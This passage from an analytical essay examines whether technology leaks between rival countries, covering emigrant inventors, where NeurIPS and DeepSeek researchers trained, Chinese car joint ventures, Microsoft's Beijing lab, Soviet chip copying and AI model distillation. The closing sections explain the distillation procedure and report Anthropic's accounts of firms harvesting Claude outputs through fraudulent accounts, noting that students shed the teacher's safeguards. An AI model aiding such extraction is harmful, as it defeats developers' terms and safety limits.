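Here Y is manufacturing output, S is the strength of the scientific ties, and a stands for everything else that affects output. Kerr's estimates of β were between 0.1 and 0.3. Output would therefore rise by about 1 to 3 percent if ties became 10 percent stronger, and by about 7 to 23 percent if they became twice as strong.

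The causation might run the other way, because a booming industry at home could lead more of its engineers to train or work in America. Kerr addressed this by using changes in American immigration quotas, which altered the number of emigrants for reasons unrelated to their home industries.

This is good evidence that emigrants send useful knowledge home, so it supports the weak form of the second premise. It is much weaker evidence for the strong form, because a research community abroad takes years to double in size and the resulting gain in output is modest. Much manufacturing also relies on established technology that nobody is trying to keep secret. Names are a rough guide too, since an inventor called Wang may have been born in Ohio and know nobody in China.

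America benefits from the same people. The Cleveland Fed's *US Ethnic Scientists and Entrepreneurs* (2007), which describes the patent data, reports that ethnic inventors were contributing increasingly to American technology, especially in high-technology fields.

### Where leading AI researchers train and work

Most counts of leading AI researchers cover people with papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's top conferences, and use the country of each person's first degree as a rough sign of origin. MacroPolo did this for 2019 and 2022. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, Carnegie Endowment, September 2026) repeated the count for 2025. The 2019 figures below are from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the rest are from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

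| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| With a first degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Other counts support this. The Economist randomly sampled 600 papers from the 2025 conference and found that 37 percent of the authors worked at Chinese organizations and 32 percent at American ones. At another leading AI conference in 2026, mainland China and Hong Kong together accounted for more than half of the papers and the United States for about 32 percent, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026).

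Chinese researchers are not disappearing from America, although the last row of the table might suggest that they are. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that Ma and Yang's data include 1,460 authors with a Chinese first degree in 2022 and 5,903 in 2025. About 630 of the first group and 1,830 of the second worked outside China, which is 20 percent of everyone tracked in 2022 and 18 percent in 2025. Because the conference grew from 9,617 authors to 25,677, the total number of Chinese-trained authors abroad probably more than doubled.

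America relies heavily on researchers educated in China. About 35 percent of the authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, and the same share had one from America, according to La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a Spanish version of The Economist's article.

The Carnegie Endowment also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures match the difference between the number of authors who work in each country and the number who took their first degree there. They therefore include moves made before 2025, so a researcher who left China in 2005 still counts as a loss.

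### What conference authors can and can't show

Authorship at NeurIPS is a reasonable guide to who publishes good research, because NeurIPS is selective and the same method has now covered three of its conferences over six years. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) treated NeurIPS authors as roughly the top fifth of the field. But the number of accepted papers more than doubled, from 2,671 in 2022 to 5,823 in 2025, so a 2025 author may be less exceptional.

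Stan (2026) explained in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Ma and Yang took their data from OpenReview, where researchers enter their own career histories. Their sample has too many academics and too few people from industry, although they thought this did not change the direction of the results for China and the United States. The Economist gave two further reasons for caution. Chinese academics may have stronger incentives to publish at NeurIPS, because they often need papers at top conferences for promotion, and leading American researchers increasingly work at frontier labs that publish little.

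Those labs hold the unpublished know-how a rival would most want, so the counts are weakest for the people who matter most to the second premise. The Economist did look at 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

### Most of those in America stayed

Sheehan and Zhuang followed the same people over time, whereas a count at each conference compares different groups. MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors included 100 who had a Chinese first degree and did research at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere. With only 100 people, the underlying rate of return could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 18 percent, which is a small minority even at the upper end.

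Earlier evidence was similar. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* cites a study of Chinese citizens who earned AI doctorates in the United States. Through 2018, nine in ten stayed for at least five years.

The Economist found more people going home. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. Both results can be right, because Sheehan and Zhuang followed researchers who were already in America in 2019, while The Economist's 2025 figure includes people who studied in any foreign country and may have gone home straight after graduating.

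The few who return can still have a large effect. Five of the ten in the follow-up became professors at leading Chinese universities, two founded companies, and two took senior positions at large technology companies. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the best open-weight models, and some American start-ups now build on them. Some of what Yang learned at Carnegie Mellon may therefore have returned to the United States through a Chinese product.

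Researchers also move directly between companies. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Yao Shunyu, a top researcher at OpenAI, left for Tencent and became its chief AI scientist. A move like this can give a competitor much more recent know-how than a doctoral student usually takes home, even if the researcher copies no files. There is no good count of such moves.

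### Where DeepSeek's authors trained

DeepSeek is the most closely studied case. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex, the database that Gallo and colleagues also used, for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They found where 201 of them had worked or studied. Of these, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American one at some point, 31 of them for a single year.

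In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart added two papers, which raised the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had an American affiliation. Among those who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China.

Zegart and Johnston's data cannot establish their conclusion that American institutions train researchers who then leave. They started with people who had written a Chinese company's papers, so most of the researchers they found had ended up in China. Anyone who left Beijing for a doctorate at Stanford and then joined Google would be missing. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America, so they give a much better estimate of how many stay.

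Some records in the DeepSeek data also seem to combine different people with the same name. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) describes how common names, abbreviations and spelling differences make it hard to identify individual researchers. Zegart and Johnston's list of American affiliations includes Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer center in Texas, which are unlikely employers for people who build language models. Zegart and Johnston also count Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although he earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University and built his businesses in China.

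The Economist reported that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from outside China. Zegart and Johnston recorded American or British affiliations for several of them. These could be short visits, jobs or cases of mistaken identity, and mistaken identity would tend to exaggerate the team's foreign experience.

If more than half of the team never worked or studied abroad, DeepSeek probably did not depend mainly on returnees. Returnees may still have contributed more per person, since the authors with American affiliations had more citations than the rest. But older researchers have had more time to collect citations, and a profile that combines two people will have the citations of both.

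A team trained at home may still have learned a great deal from abroad. Affiliations do not show which papers people read, whom they met at conferences or where their professors trained. DeepSeek did use American work, since some of the smaller models it released with R1 were versions of Meta's Llama that it had trained further. The authors' careers are therefore evidence against the explanation that DeepSeek succeeded because America trained its engineers, but they do not show how much those engineers learned from America.

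### Travel limits and visas

Both governments now restrict the movement of researchers. Besides the travel approvals that Bloomberg reported for selected AI staff and some of their relatives, China has rules that let it stop citizens from leaving the country for months or years. According to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), these rules apply to people who break export controls in ways that threaten industrial or technological security. Chinese officials seem concerned with keeping know-how as well as acquiring it. Keeping engineers in China stops them from explaining methods to American colleagues, but also from learning methods from them.

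In 2020 the United States suspended entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions connected to China's strategy of combining military and civilian technology. In September 2026 Stan reported that the Trump administration had proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The Carnegie Endowment named tighter visa rules and better jobs in China as likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay there.

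Visa limits can keep know-how from a rival, but they also turn away people who would have worked for the host country. If nine in ten Chinese graduates stay in America, excluding ten at random prevents one from taking skills home and deprives America of nine researchers. Excluding people with military ties looks like a better trade-off because they may be more likely to return, which favors narrow rules over broad ones. Zwetsloot reports in *China's Approach to Tech Talent* that Chinese officials see America's ability to attract and keep Chinese researchers as a serious obstacle to their technological ambitions. They would be unlikely to think this if emigration were mainly a way for China to learn.

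### How to measure the net flow

Migration carries knowledge out of the host country, but it also brings talent in. In AI, the United States has clearly gained more people than it has lost. In 2025, 30 researchers with a Chinese first degree worked there for every researcher with an American first degree who worked in China, down from 46 in 2022.

It is harder to tell which country has gained more knowledge. Because people can share knowledge without losing it, America could gain thousands of Chinese researchers and still give away an important training method through one who leaves, which a head count would show as a loss of only one person.

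Better career data would help a little. *Talent In, Talent Out*, from interface, uses online profiles from a database of 616 million people. These profiles can capture moves between companies that conference papers miss, but they don't show what the researchers knew or whether their new employers used that knowledge.

A better test would borrow the design of the émigré study. Economists could compare techniques whose specialists moved from American laboratories to Chinese ones with similar techniques whose specialists stayed. If Chinese companies adopted the first group sooner, the difference would be an estimate of how much time the moves saved them. The same comparison for Chinese researchers who joined American laboratories would measure the flow the other way. Nobody outside the companies can do this properly, because frontier labs rarely disclose which techniques they use or when they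 started using them.

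## Trade, joint ventures and foreign investment

Engineers can learn foreign methods without leaving home if a foreign company opens a factory or laboratory nearby. The argument's third premise is that local firms learn this way from trade and investment. They often do, but a foreign company has some control over whom it teaches and good reason not to teach its competitors.

### Why companies teach suppliers but not competitors

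A foreign carmaker that opens a plant and buys castings from a local foundry gets better parts if it shows the foundry how to reduce defects, but it may lose customers if it shows a local carmaker the same thing. In *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?* (2004), Javorcik thought economists had overlooked this difference. Most had looked for benefits among local firms in the same industry as the foreign investors, and in developing countries they had usually found none.

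Javorcik describes a Czech company that made aluminum castings for the car industry. After it signed its first contract with a multinational, the multinational's staff visited two days a month to help improve quality control. The Czech company then used the same improvements on production lines for other customers, which is a spillover because the multinational gained nothing from it.

Multinationals can also try to keep competitors from learning by using patents and secrecy, paying workers enough to stay, or investing where local firms cannot copy them. Their arrival may even make local competitors less productive, even if those competitors learn from them. A factory that loses customers still has to pay for its building and machines, so each item it makes costs more.

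One would therefore expect foreign investment to help local suppliers, and to do little for local competitors or even harm them.

### What happened to local firms

Javorcik tested this on Lithuanian manufacturers between 1996 and 2000, with survey data on about 1,900 to 2,700 firms a year. For each industry j, she calculated how much of its output went to other industries with foreign owners:

Bⱼ = Σ αⱼₖHₖ

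Here αⱼₖ is the share of industry j's output that goes to industry k, and Hₖ is the extent of foreign ownership in industry k. In her example, a sugar industry sells half its output to jam makers, none of which are foreign-owned, and half to chocolate makers, which are half foreign-owned. B is then ½ × 0 + ½ × ½, or 0.25. She tested whether firms produced more from the same capital, labor and materials when B was higher, allowing for changes in demand and competition.

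When B was one standard deviation higher, or about four percentage points, each domestic firm in the supplying industry produced 15 percent more. The effect is large, since the average B in Lithuania rose by slightly more than four points in those four years. Javorcik found no robust evidence that local firms gained from foreign investors in their own industry.

The suppliers gained from investors who shared ownership with a local partner, but not from those who owned the whole company. Companies with a local partner probably bought more of their parts locally. In a survey in neighboring Latvia, more than half of partly foreign-owned companies bought their inputs locally, compared with 9 percent of wholly foreign-owned ones.

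Javorcik knew which industries supplied foreign companies, but not which firms did. Alfaro and colleagues used Costa Rican tax records of sales between individual firms and found similar results. They report that four years after a firm began supplying a multinational, it had 26 percent more workers and was 4 to 9 percent more productive. It also sold 20 percent more to its other customers, so its growth did not come only from sales to the multinational.

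Local competitors did worse. Aitken and Harrison (1999) studied more than 4,000 Venezuelan plants and found that domestic ones became less productive as foreign ownership in their industry increased. Lu, Tao and Zhu (2017) found the same in China, which opened some industries to foreign investors more than others when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. These results don't rule out learning, because domestic firms may have picked up new methods and lost customers at the same time, and an estimate of productivity combines the two effects.

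American manufacturers do seem to have learned from foreign competitors. Keller and Yeaple (2009) attributed about 14 percent of American firms' productivity growth between 1987 and 1996 to foreign companies in the same industry, with the largest effects in technology-intensive industries. This is better evidence for the third premise in AI than the Lithuanian study. Today's Chinese AI companies are highly capable firms in an advanced industry, so they are more like American manufacturers of the 1990s than Venezuelan factories of the 1970s and 1980s.

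Knowledge is hard to transfer even within a company, so an American multinational may carry out a production step at home and ship the finished part instead of explaining the step to its foreign affiliate. The affiliate can then use the part without learning how to make it. Keller and Yeaple (2013) found that the difficulty of transferring knowledge helps explain why affiliates farther from headquarters sell less, and why companies in knowledge-intensive industries put more of their knowledge into the parts they ship.

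An affiliate may also lose what it has learned. Alfaro and colleagues cite evidence that the productivity gains from multinational ownership reverse when the multinational sells the affiliate.

### Technology for access to the Chinese car market

China wanted foreign carmakers to teach Chinese ones, so it let them build cars in China only through joint ventures, companies they owned together with a Chinese carmaker. The foreign carmaker could hold no more than half of the shares. It contributed know-how and existing models, while the Chinese partner provided factories and workers. Economists call this arrangement quid pro quo. The Chinese partner could also sell cars under its own brand, so the foreign company risked training a competitor. But it gained access to a market that grew from 850,000 new passenger vehicles in 2001 to 24.7 million in 2017.

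Bai, Barwick and colleagues examined how much the Chinese partners learned in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (2024). They used surveys by the research company J.D. Power, which asked owners of nearly every model made in China between 2001 and 2014 about defects and other aspects of quality. Almost all Chinese cars improved in those years, so an improvement in a partner's cars would not prove that the partner had learned from the joint venture.

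The economists therefore looked at what each car was good at compared with its own overall quality. BMW's joint venture with Brilliance made cars with strong engines, while Toyota's with First Auto Works (FAW) made fuel-efficient ones. If Brilliance's own cars also had relatively strong engines, and FAW's were relatively efficient, each had probably learned from its partner. Leaving out changes over time, the economists divided up each score as follows:

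Sᵢₖ = aᵢ + bₖ + rᵢₖ

Here Sᵢₖ is model i's score on quality k, such as its engine. aᵢ is the model's overall quality, and bₖ is the usual score on quality k for cars of its class. The remainder, rᵢₖ, is the model's relative strength.

When a joint venture's model was one standard deviation stronger in some area, the Chinese partner's own models in the same class were 0.098 standard deviations stronger in that area than those of other Chinese carmakers. This link was 17 percent as strong as the one between two models from the same joint venture. The partners had learned something, but most of the foreign company's unusual strengths had not carried over.

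To test whether companies had chosen partners with similar strengths, Bai and colleagues repeated the analysis for joint ventures formed in the 1980s and 1990s, when most Chinese carmakers knew too little about passenger cars to have such strengths. The pattern was still there, and partners came to resemble each other gradually, as one would expect if they were learning.

Much of the know-how seems to have moved with workers. Among those who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker, 27 percent joined the venture's own Chinese partner, three times the share expected if they had moved at random. Partners also had more suppliers in common. Bai and colleagues estimated that the extra worker movement accounted for 34 percent of the effect and shared suppliers for 14 percent. Their earlier draft, *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (2023), put these shares at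 54 and 65 percent, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Patents played little part, as only 27 of the 10,626 patent transfers and licenses involving Chinese car companies came from a joint venture.

### Why ownership explains only 8 percent of the improvement

The Chinese partners' own models had 498 defects per 100 cars in 2001 and 123 in 2014, an improvement of 375. Joint-venture cars averaged 179 defects over the period. Bai and colleagues assumed that the ownership tie closed 9.8 percent of the initial gap, in line with their estimate of 0.098:

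(498 − 179) × 0.098 ≈ 31 fewer defects

31 / 375 ≈ 8.3 percent of the improvement

Bai and colleagues (2025) gave the same percentage when they published the study in the *American Economic Review*.

The 8 percent covers only what the partners learned beyond what other Chinese carmakers did, which is much less than everything China learned from foreign carmakers. It leaves out benefits that reached the whole industry. For example, a parts maker might improve its brakes to satisfy Honda and then sell them to every carmaker in China, or an engineer trained at a Volkswagen joint venture might join a company with no foreign partner. The figure also excludes reductions in production costs.

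The estimate also depends on how learning is assumed to accumulate. In the 2023 draft, the ownership tie reduced defects by about 5 per 100 cars between 2007 and 2014 if each year's benefit depended on the gap between joint-venture quality that year and the partners' quality in 2007. The reduction was about 24 if the partners learned from the current gap each year and the gains accumulated.

The draft also gives average defects for each type of carmaker:

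| Defects per 100 cars | 2003 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ventures | 278 | 94 |
| Chinese carmakers with a foreign partner | 508 | 123 |
| Chinese carmakers without one | 349 | 134 |

Chinese carmakers without a foreign partner started with better cars than those with one, but by 2014 their cars were slightly worse. BYD, one of the carmakers without a partner at the time, later became China's largest carmaker. These companies may have learned a lot from foreign companies without owning part of a joint venture, because they could hire from joint ventures and buy from their suppliers.

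Sharing a factory did not guarantee learning either. From 1984, General Motors and Toyota jointly ran a plant in California that used Toyota's production system. GM executives tried to introduce the system at their other American plants, but after more than two decades they had largely failed. Organizational knowledge may not transfer even when the company that has it is willing to teach it.

### What the bargain cost, and who agreed to it

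Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott (2015) used a model of the world economy to estimate the wider effects of quid pro quo. In their model, companies invest in "technology capital", know-how they can use in many places at once. Foreign companies must hand over some of it to operate in China, and do so if they expect the profits there to be worth it.

In a simulation by Alfaro and colleagues, the policy raised consumption in China by nearly 5 percent and lowered it in advanced economies by 0.3 to 0.5 percent. Companies also had less reason to develop new technology, because they expected to give some of it away. These figures depend on assumptions about how much know-how was transferred and how useful it was.

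Consumption is also a poor measure of what worries governments. Handing over one technique might barely reduce American consumption and still help the Chinese military. Alfaro and colleagues call this a geopolitical externality, because the company that makes the deal does not bear the resulting harm to its country's security.

In *Does Technology Transfer from the US to China harm American firms*, Menaldo and Wittstock argue that China acquired most Western technology through ordinary business, including licenses, imported machinery and foreign investment. They also think coercion is self-defeating, because an owner forced to hand over technology has little reason to share the know-how needed to use it. They take no position on whether the practice threatens national security.

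Some companies had less choice than Menaldo and Wittstock suggest. In a 2018 report by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, 21 percent of 434 companies said they had faced pressure to transfer technology. The figure was 44 percent in aerospace. Companies under pressure could still refuse and give up the Chinese market, however. The government would have had little reason to bargain for their technology if it had been bound to reach China anyway.

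### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

The closest AI has come to the car joint ventures is Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998 and owned outright. American companies rarely did research of this quality in China. Alfaro and colleagues report that inventors based in China account for less than 1 percent of the patents held by American multinationals that were granted in the United States, Europe and Japan between 1980 and 2014.

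The laboratory's best-known work solved a problem with deep neural networks, which process information through many layers. By 2015, researchers had found that adding layers eventually made a network worse, even on the examples used to train it. Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun solved this by adding the input of each small block of layers to its output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the block's input, F(x) is what its layers compute, and y is its output. If changing x wouldn't help, the layers can learn to make F(x) close to zero, so that x passes through almost unchanged. The researchers used this design to train a 152-layer network, which won that year's ImageNet image-recognition competition.

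The United States got one of the basic components of modern AI from an American company's laboratory in China. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition," a 2015 paper from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, showed how to train very deep neural networks by adding shortcuts that carry signals past some of the layers. Because the method was published, American companies could use it as soon as Chinese ones could. Google's researchers built these shortcuts into the transformer in 2017, and nearly every large language model still has them.

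Three of the four researchers took their know-how to Chinese companies. Sun and Zhang joined Megvii, a facial-recognition company that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2019, and Ren helped found Momenta, which develops self-driving technology. The fourth, Kaiming He, left for Facebook in 2016. Other former staff had even more influence on Chinese industry. Wang Jian started Alibaba's cloud computing business, Tang Xiaoou co-founded the AI company SenseTime, and Zhang Yaqin, who once ran the laboratory, became president of Baidu.

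The laboratory also trained students through internships and joint doctoral programs with Chinese universities. Daya Guo, a core contributor to DeepSeek's R1, earned his doctorate at Sun Yat-sen University in one of these programs. A count of foreign degrees would treat him as trained entirely in China, although an American company helped train him.

Microsoft gained a large group of excellent researchers, many of whom might not have wanted to move to America. Their work on speech, translation and computer vision was useful for its products. Harry Shum, who had run the Beijing laboratory, later led all of the company's AI research. Other companies have learned from their foreign laboratories. Alfaro and colleagues cite a study of British manufacturers in the 1990s that found those with many inventors in the United States gained the most from the growth of American research.

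Nobody has measured whether China or the United States gained more from Microsoft's laboratory, because that would require knowing what its researchers would have done without it. Some might have joined Chinese companies sooner and with less training. Others might have gone abroad for a doctorate and stayed, as most Chinese AI graduates in America did, in which case Microsoft helped China keep them.

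Microsoft still had some control over what its researchers in Beijing could learn. The New York Times reported in January 2024 that the company had barred them from work on quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media. Colleagues at a new outpost in Vancouver had freer access to computing power and OpenAI's systems. Such restrictions can keep newer techniques from a foreign laboratory, though its former staff keep the knowledge they already have.

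### Can averages tell us about a technology race?

One could object that most of these studies measure the average effect of foreign investment on ordinary industries, while a technology race may depend on a few techniques. If a foreign investor revealed one important training method, that could matter more than all the improvements to castings in Lithuania, and an average over thousands of firms can't rule out such a case.

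The car study comes closest to answering the objection because it measured whether Chinese partners picked up what each foreign company did best. Even for joint ventures formed before 2000, the partners' cars shared this relative strength only 28 percent as much as two models from the same venture did. Companies also guard their best technology most closely. Alfaro and colleagues cite evidence that multinationals transfer less sophisticated technology to affiliates they only partly own, whose other owners might use it to compete with them.

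A company could still give away important knowledge by mistake, or because the knowledge matters more to a rival state than to the company's profits. In AI, this seems more likely with hardware than with training methods. A frontier lab has little need to teach a Chinese supplier how it trains its models, but a chipmaker that opens a factory in China has to teach local engineers to run it, and some of them may later join Chinese competitors.

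### What happened without state policy

China's early car joint ventures show how little technical knowledge foreign investment can transfer on its own. China made only 2,600 passenger vehicles in 1978, and its first joint venture with a foreign carmaker began in 1983. Foreign companies formed these ventures partly to avoid a tariff of about 250 percent. They mostly assembled cars from kits of imported parts, and their Chinese partners learned little about how to design a car or make its components.

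In 1994 the government banned these kits, formally capped foreign ownership at half, and required joint ventures to set up research centers and use local parts. The share of locally made parts in Volkswagen's Jetta rose from 24 percent that year to 84 percent in 2000. Even then, most Chinese partners had no passenger cars of their own. The government offered tax incentives for research and domestic brands from 2004. Two of the largest partners, FAW and SAIC, launched their own brands in 2006, 23 years after the first joint venture.

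Bai and colleagues did not estimate what would have happened without these policies. Foreign companies might have brought better technology if they had owned their Chinese factories outright, because they could have protected it more easily. China's car market was also growing very quickly, which would have encouraged local production under almost any rules.

By the time China lifted the ownership cap in 2022, it had experienced workers and capable suppliers who could spread know-how without further government help. Bai and colleagues expect them to continue. But the original bargain worked because foreign carmakers wanted to sell cars in China. The Chinese government has much less to offer OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not make their models available there.

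## Learning from a rival's products: reverse engineering and distillation

A rival that can't hire a foreign company's engineers or share a factory with it may still be able to buy the company's products. The argument's fourth premise is that this is enough, because the rival can then reverse-engineer the product or, if it is an AI model, distill it. Both methods work to some extent, but a product mostly contains the results of know-how, so whoever copies it has to work out much of the know-how again.

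### The Soviet order to copy American chips

In the 1960s, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics gave his engineers a smuggled Texas Instruments chip and told them to copy it "one-for-one, without any deviations". The historian Chris Miller describes the order in *Chip War* (2022). In August 2026 the newsletter AI Under Heaven used the episode to explain what Chinese AI companies risk by imitating American ones.

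Engineers can trace a chip's circuit under a microscope, but they can't see how pure the chemicals were, how hot the furnace was, or how many chips the factory threw away before it got the process right. Soviet engineers had to find this out for themselves. They were in much the same position as Collins's laser builders working only from a paper, except that the Soviet engineers could not telephone the people who knew.

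Copying also took time, and American chips kept improving. The number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about every two years. Miller cites a 1985 CIA study that found Soviet replicas of Intel and Motorola chips about five years behind. At that pace, the newest American chips had nearly six times as many transistors as the replicas. Soviet engineers could copy one chip after another successfully and never get any closer. Miller argues that the policy of copying condemned the Soviet Union to second place, because its industry always depended on what the Americans invented next.

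Exact copying worked better for products that changed more slowly. Soviet engineers took apart American B-29 bombers that had landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944, and their copy, the Tu-4, flew in 1947. It gave the Soviet Union a plane that could carry an atomic bomb, although the Americans were already developing jets.

The order to copy was only one reason the Soviet chip industry stayed behind. The industry also had poor materials, few civilian customers and limited access to Western equipment. Japanese companies also began by learning from American chips, often under license, and they overtook American companies in memory chips in the 1980s. A country can evidently start by copying and still take the lead if its engineers learn to design and manufacture their own products.

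### How distillation works

Distillation is the closest thing AI has to reverse engineering, although the developer using it never sees inside the rival's product. A weaker model, called the student, learns from a stronger one, called the teacher.

1. The developer writes or collects prompts, such as a set of difficult programming problems.
2. It sends them to the teacher and records the answers, along with any working the teacher displays.
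3. It discards wrong or badly written answers. For mathematics and code, a program can often do the checking.
4. It trains the student to produce the recorded answers when it receives the same prompts.

In the last step, the developer adjusts the student to reduce this quantity:

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the next token (a word or part of a word) in the recorded answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to L. At 0.9, it adds only 0.11. Over millions of answers, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

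Researchers at Google introduced distillation in 2015 in a narrower sense, as Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* They trained a student model on all the probabilities a teacher model assigned to possible answers, instead of on a single answer. Given a picture of a BMW, a teacher assigns nearly all the probability to "car", but it also gives "garbage truck" a much higher probability than "carrot", and the student can learn from that difference too. Companies that sell access to a language model usually return little more than text, so a competitor gets a large collection of worked examples, which Lambert thinks is better described as synthetic data.

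A developer can also use a stronger model to clean up training data and to grade the student's own attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 is easy, but checking whether a student has correctly translated a large program into another programming language takes a very capable model.

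The student model learns from successful solutions, so its developer avoids much of the trial and error needed to find them. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail at a problem many times before it finds a solution, and every attempt takes computing power. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for techniques of this kind, up from 5% in early 2024, according to an Economist article in the Hindustan Times.

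### What the student does and does not learn

The student learns skills, such as how to plan a proof or find a mistake in a program. It does not receive the teacher's weights, and its developer needs a capable model of its own to start from. The teacher's answers reveal very little about how its developer chose data, which experiments failed, or how it kept thousands of chips working together. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that distillation is unlikely to fully explain models that reason well in many settings. Their developers probably also need large-scale reinforcement learning and the software to run it.

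The skills can still spread beyond the subject of the prompts. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes internal research in which distillation helped a model acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the recorded answers contained little about those subjects. Anthropic gave no figures, but the idea is plausible because general reasoning helps with almost any technical task. The company also warned that a student does not inherit the safeguards that limit what the teacher will help with.

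### DeepSeek's experiment with smaller models

DeepSeek's own models are a good example because the company published both the teacher and the student models. It used R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples, then trained several smaller models on them, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI compared the results on three tests: AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students; MATH, a broader set of competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

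| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has about 21 times as many total parameters as the largest student, although it uses only a small fraction of them at a time. The student scores only seven points lower than R1 on AIME, which is impressive for its size.

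DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn as much without R1's examples, by training the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead. That model scored 47.0 percent on AIME, 91.6 percent on MATH and 55.0 percent on GPQA. The distilled version scored almost 26 points higher on AIME, about three higher on MATH and about seven higher on GPQA. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was cheaper and more effective for small models, but that going beyond the current frontier might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

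Distillation can preserve much more of a model's performance on one benchmark than on another. The smallest student kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 percent on AIME. On GPQA it scored 33.8 percent, when guessing among the four choices would give 25. Epoch AI found a similar gap in training compute, which distillation seemed to reduce by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH.

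Mathematics results make distillation look more effective than it generally is, for several reasons. A worked solution shows the procedure a student model has to learn, whereas a model has to store facts about chemistry or history more or less one by one, and a small model has less room for them. This may be why OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on questions that depend on recall. The MATH benchmark had also become fairly easy, so even weak reasoning models got high scores. DeepSeek's two smallest students started as versions of Qwen that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. Developers can also choose prompts that resemble a well-known test, which raises the score more than general ability.

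Epoch AI therefore looked for broader evidence, and found only a little. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, beat similar open models on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce the computing power needed across a broad range of skills severalfold, but doubted that the saving was as much as tenfold.

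### How much Chinese companies have collected

Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's reply) with its Claude models. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to train competing models without permission. The September report accused seven companies and gave counts for five of them.

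| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

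These figures explain why press totals differ. The 16 million is the sum for three companies in February, and the 151 million is for Alibaba alone. The September counts add up to about 190 million, which The Economist reported as more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months. An earlier figure for Alibaba, in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, may overlap with the 151 million, so the two should not be added together.

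The September totals are a poor way to rank the companies because Anthropic counted exchanges over different periods for different companies. DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but DeepSeek averaged about half as many exchanges a day (about 860,000, compared with Alibaba's 1.6 million).

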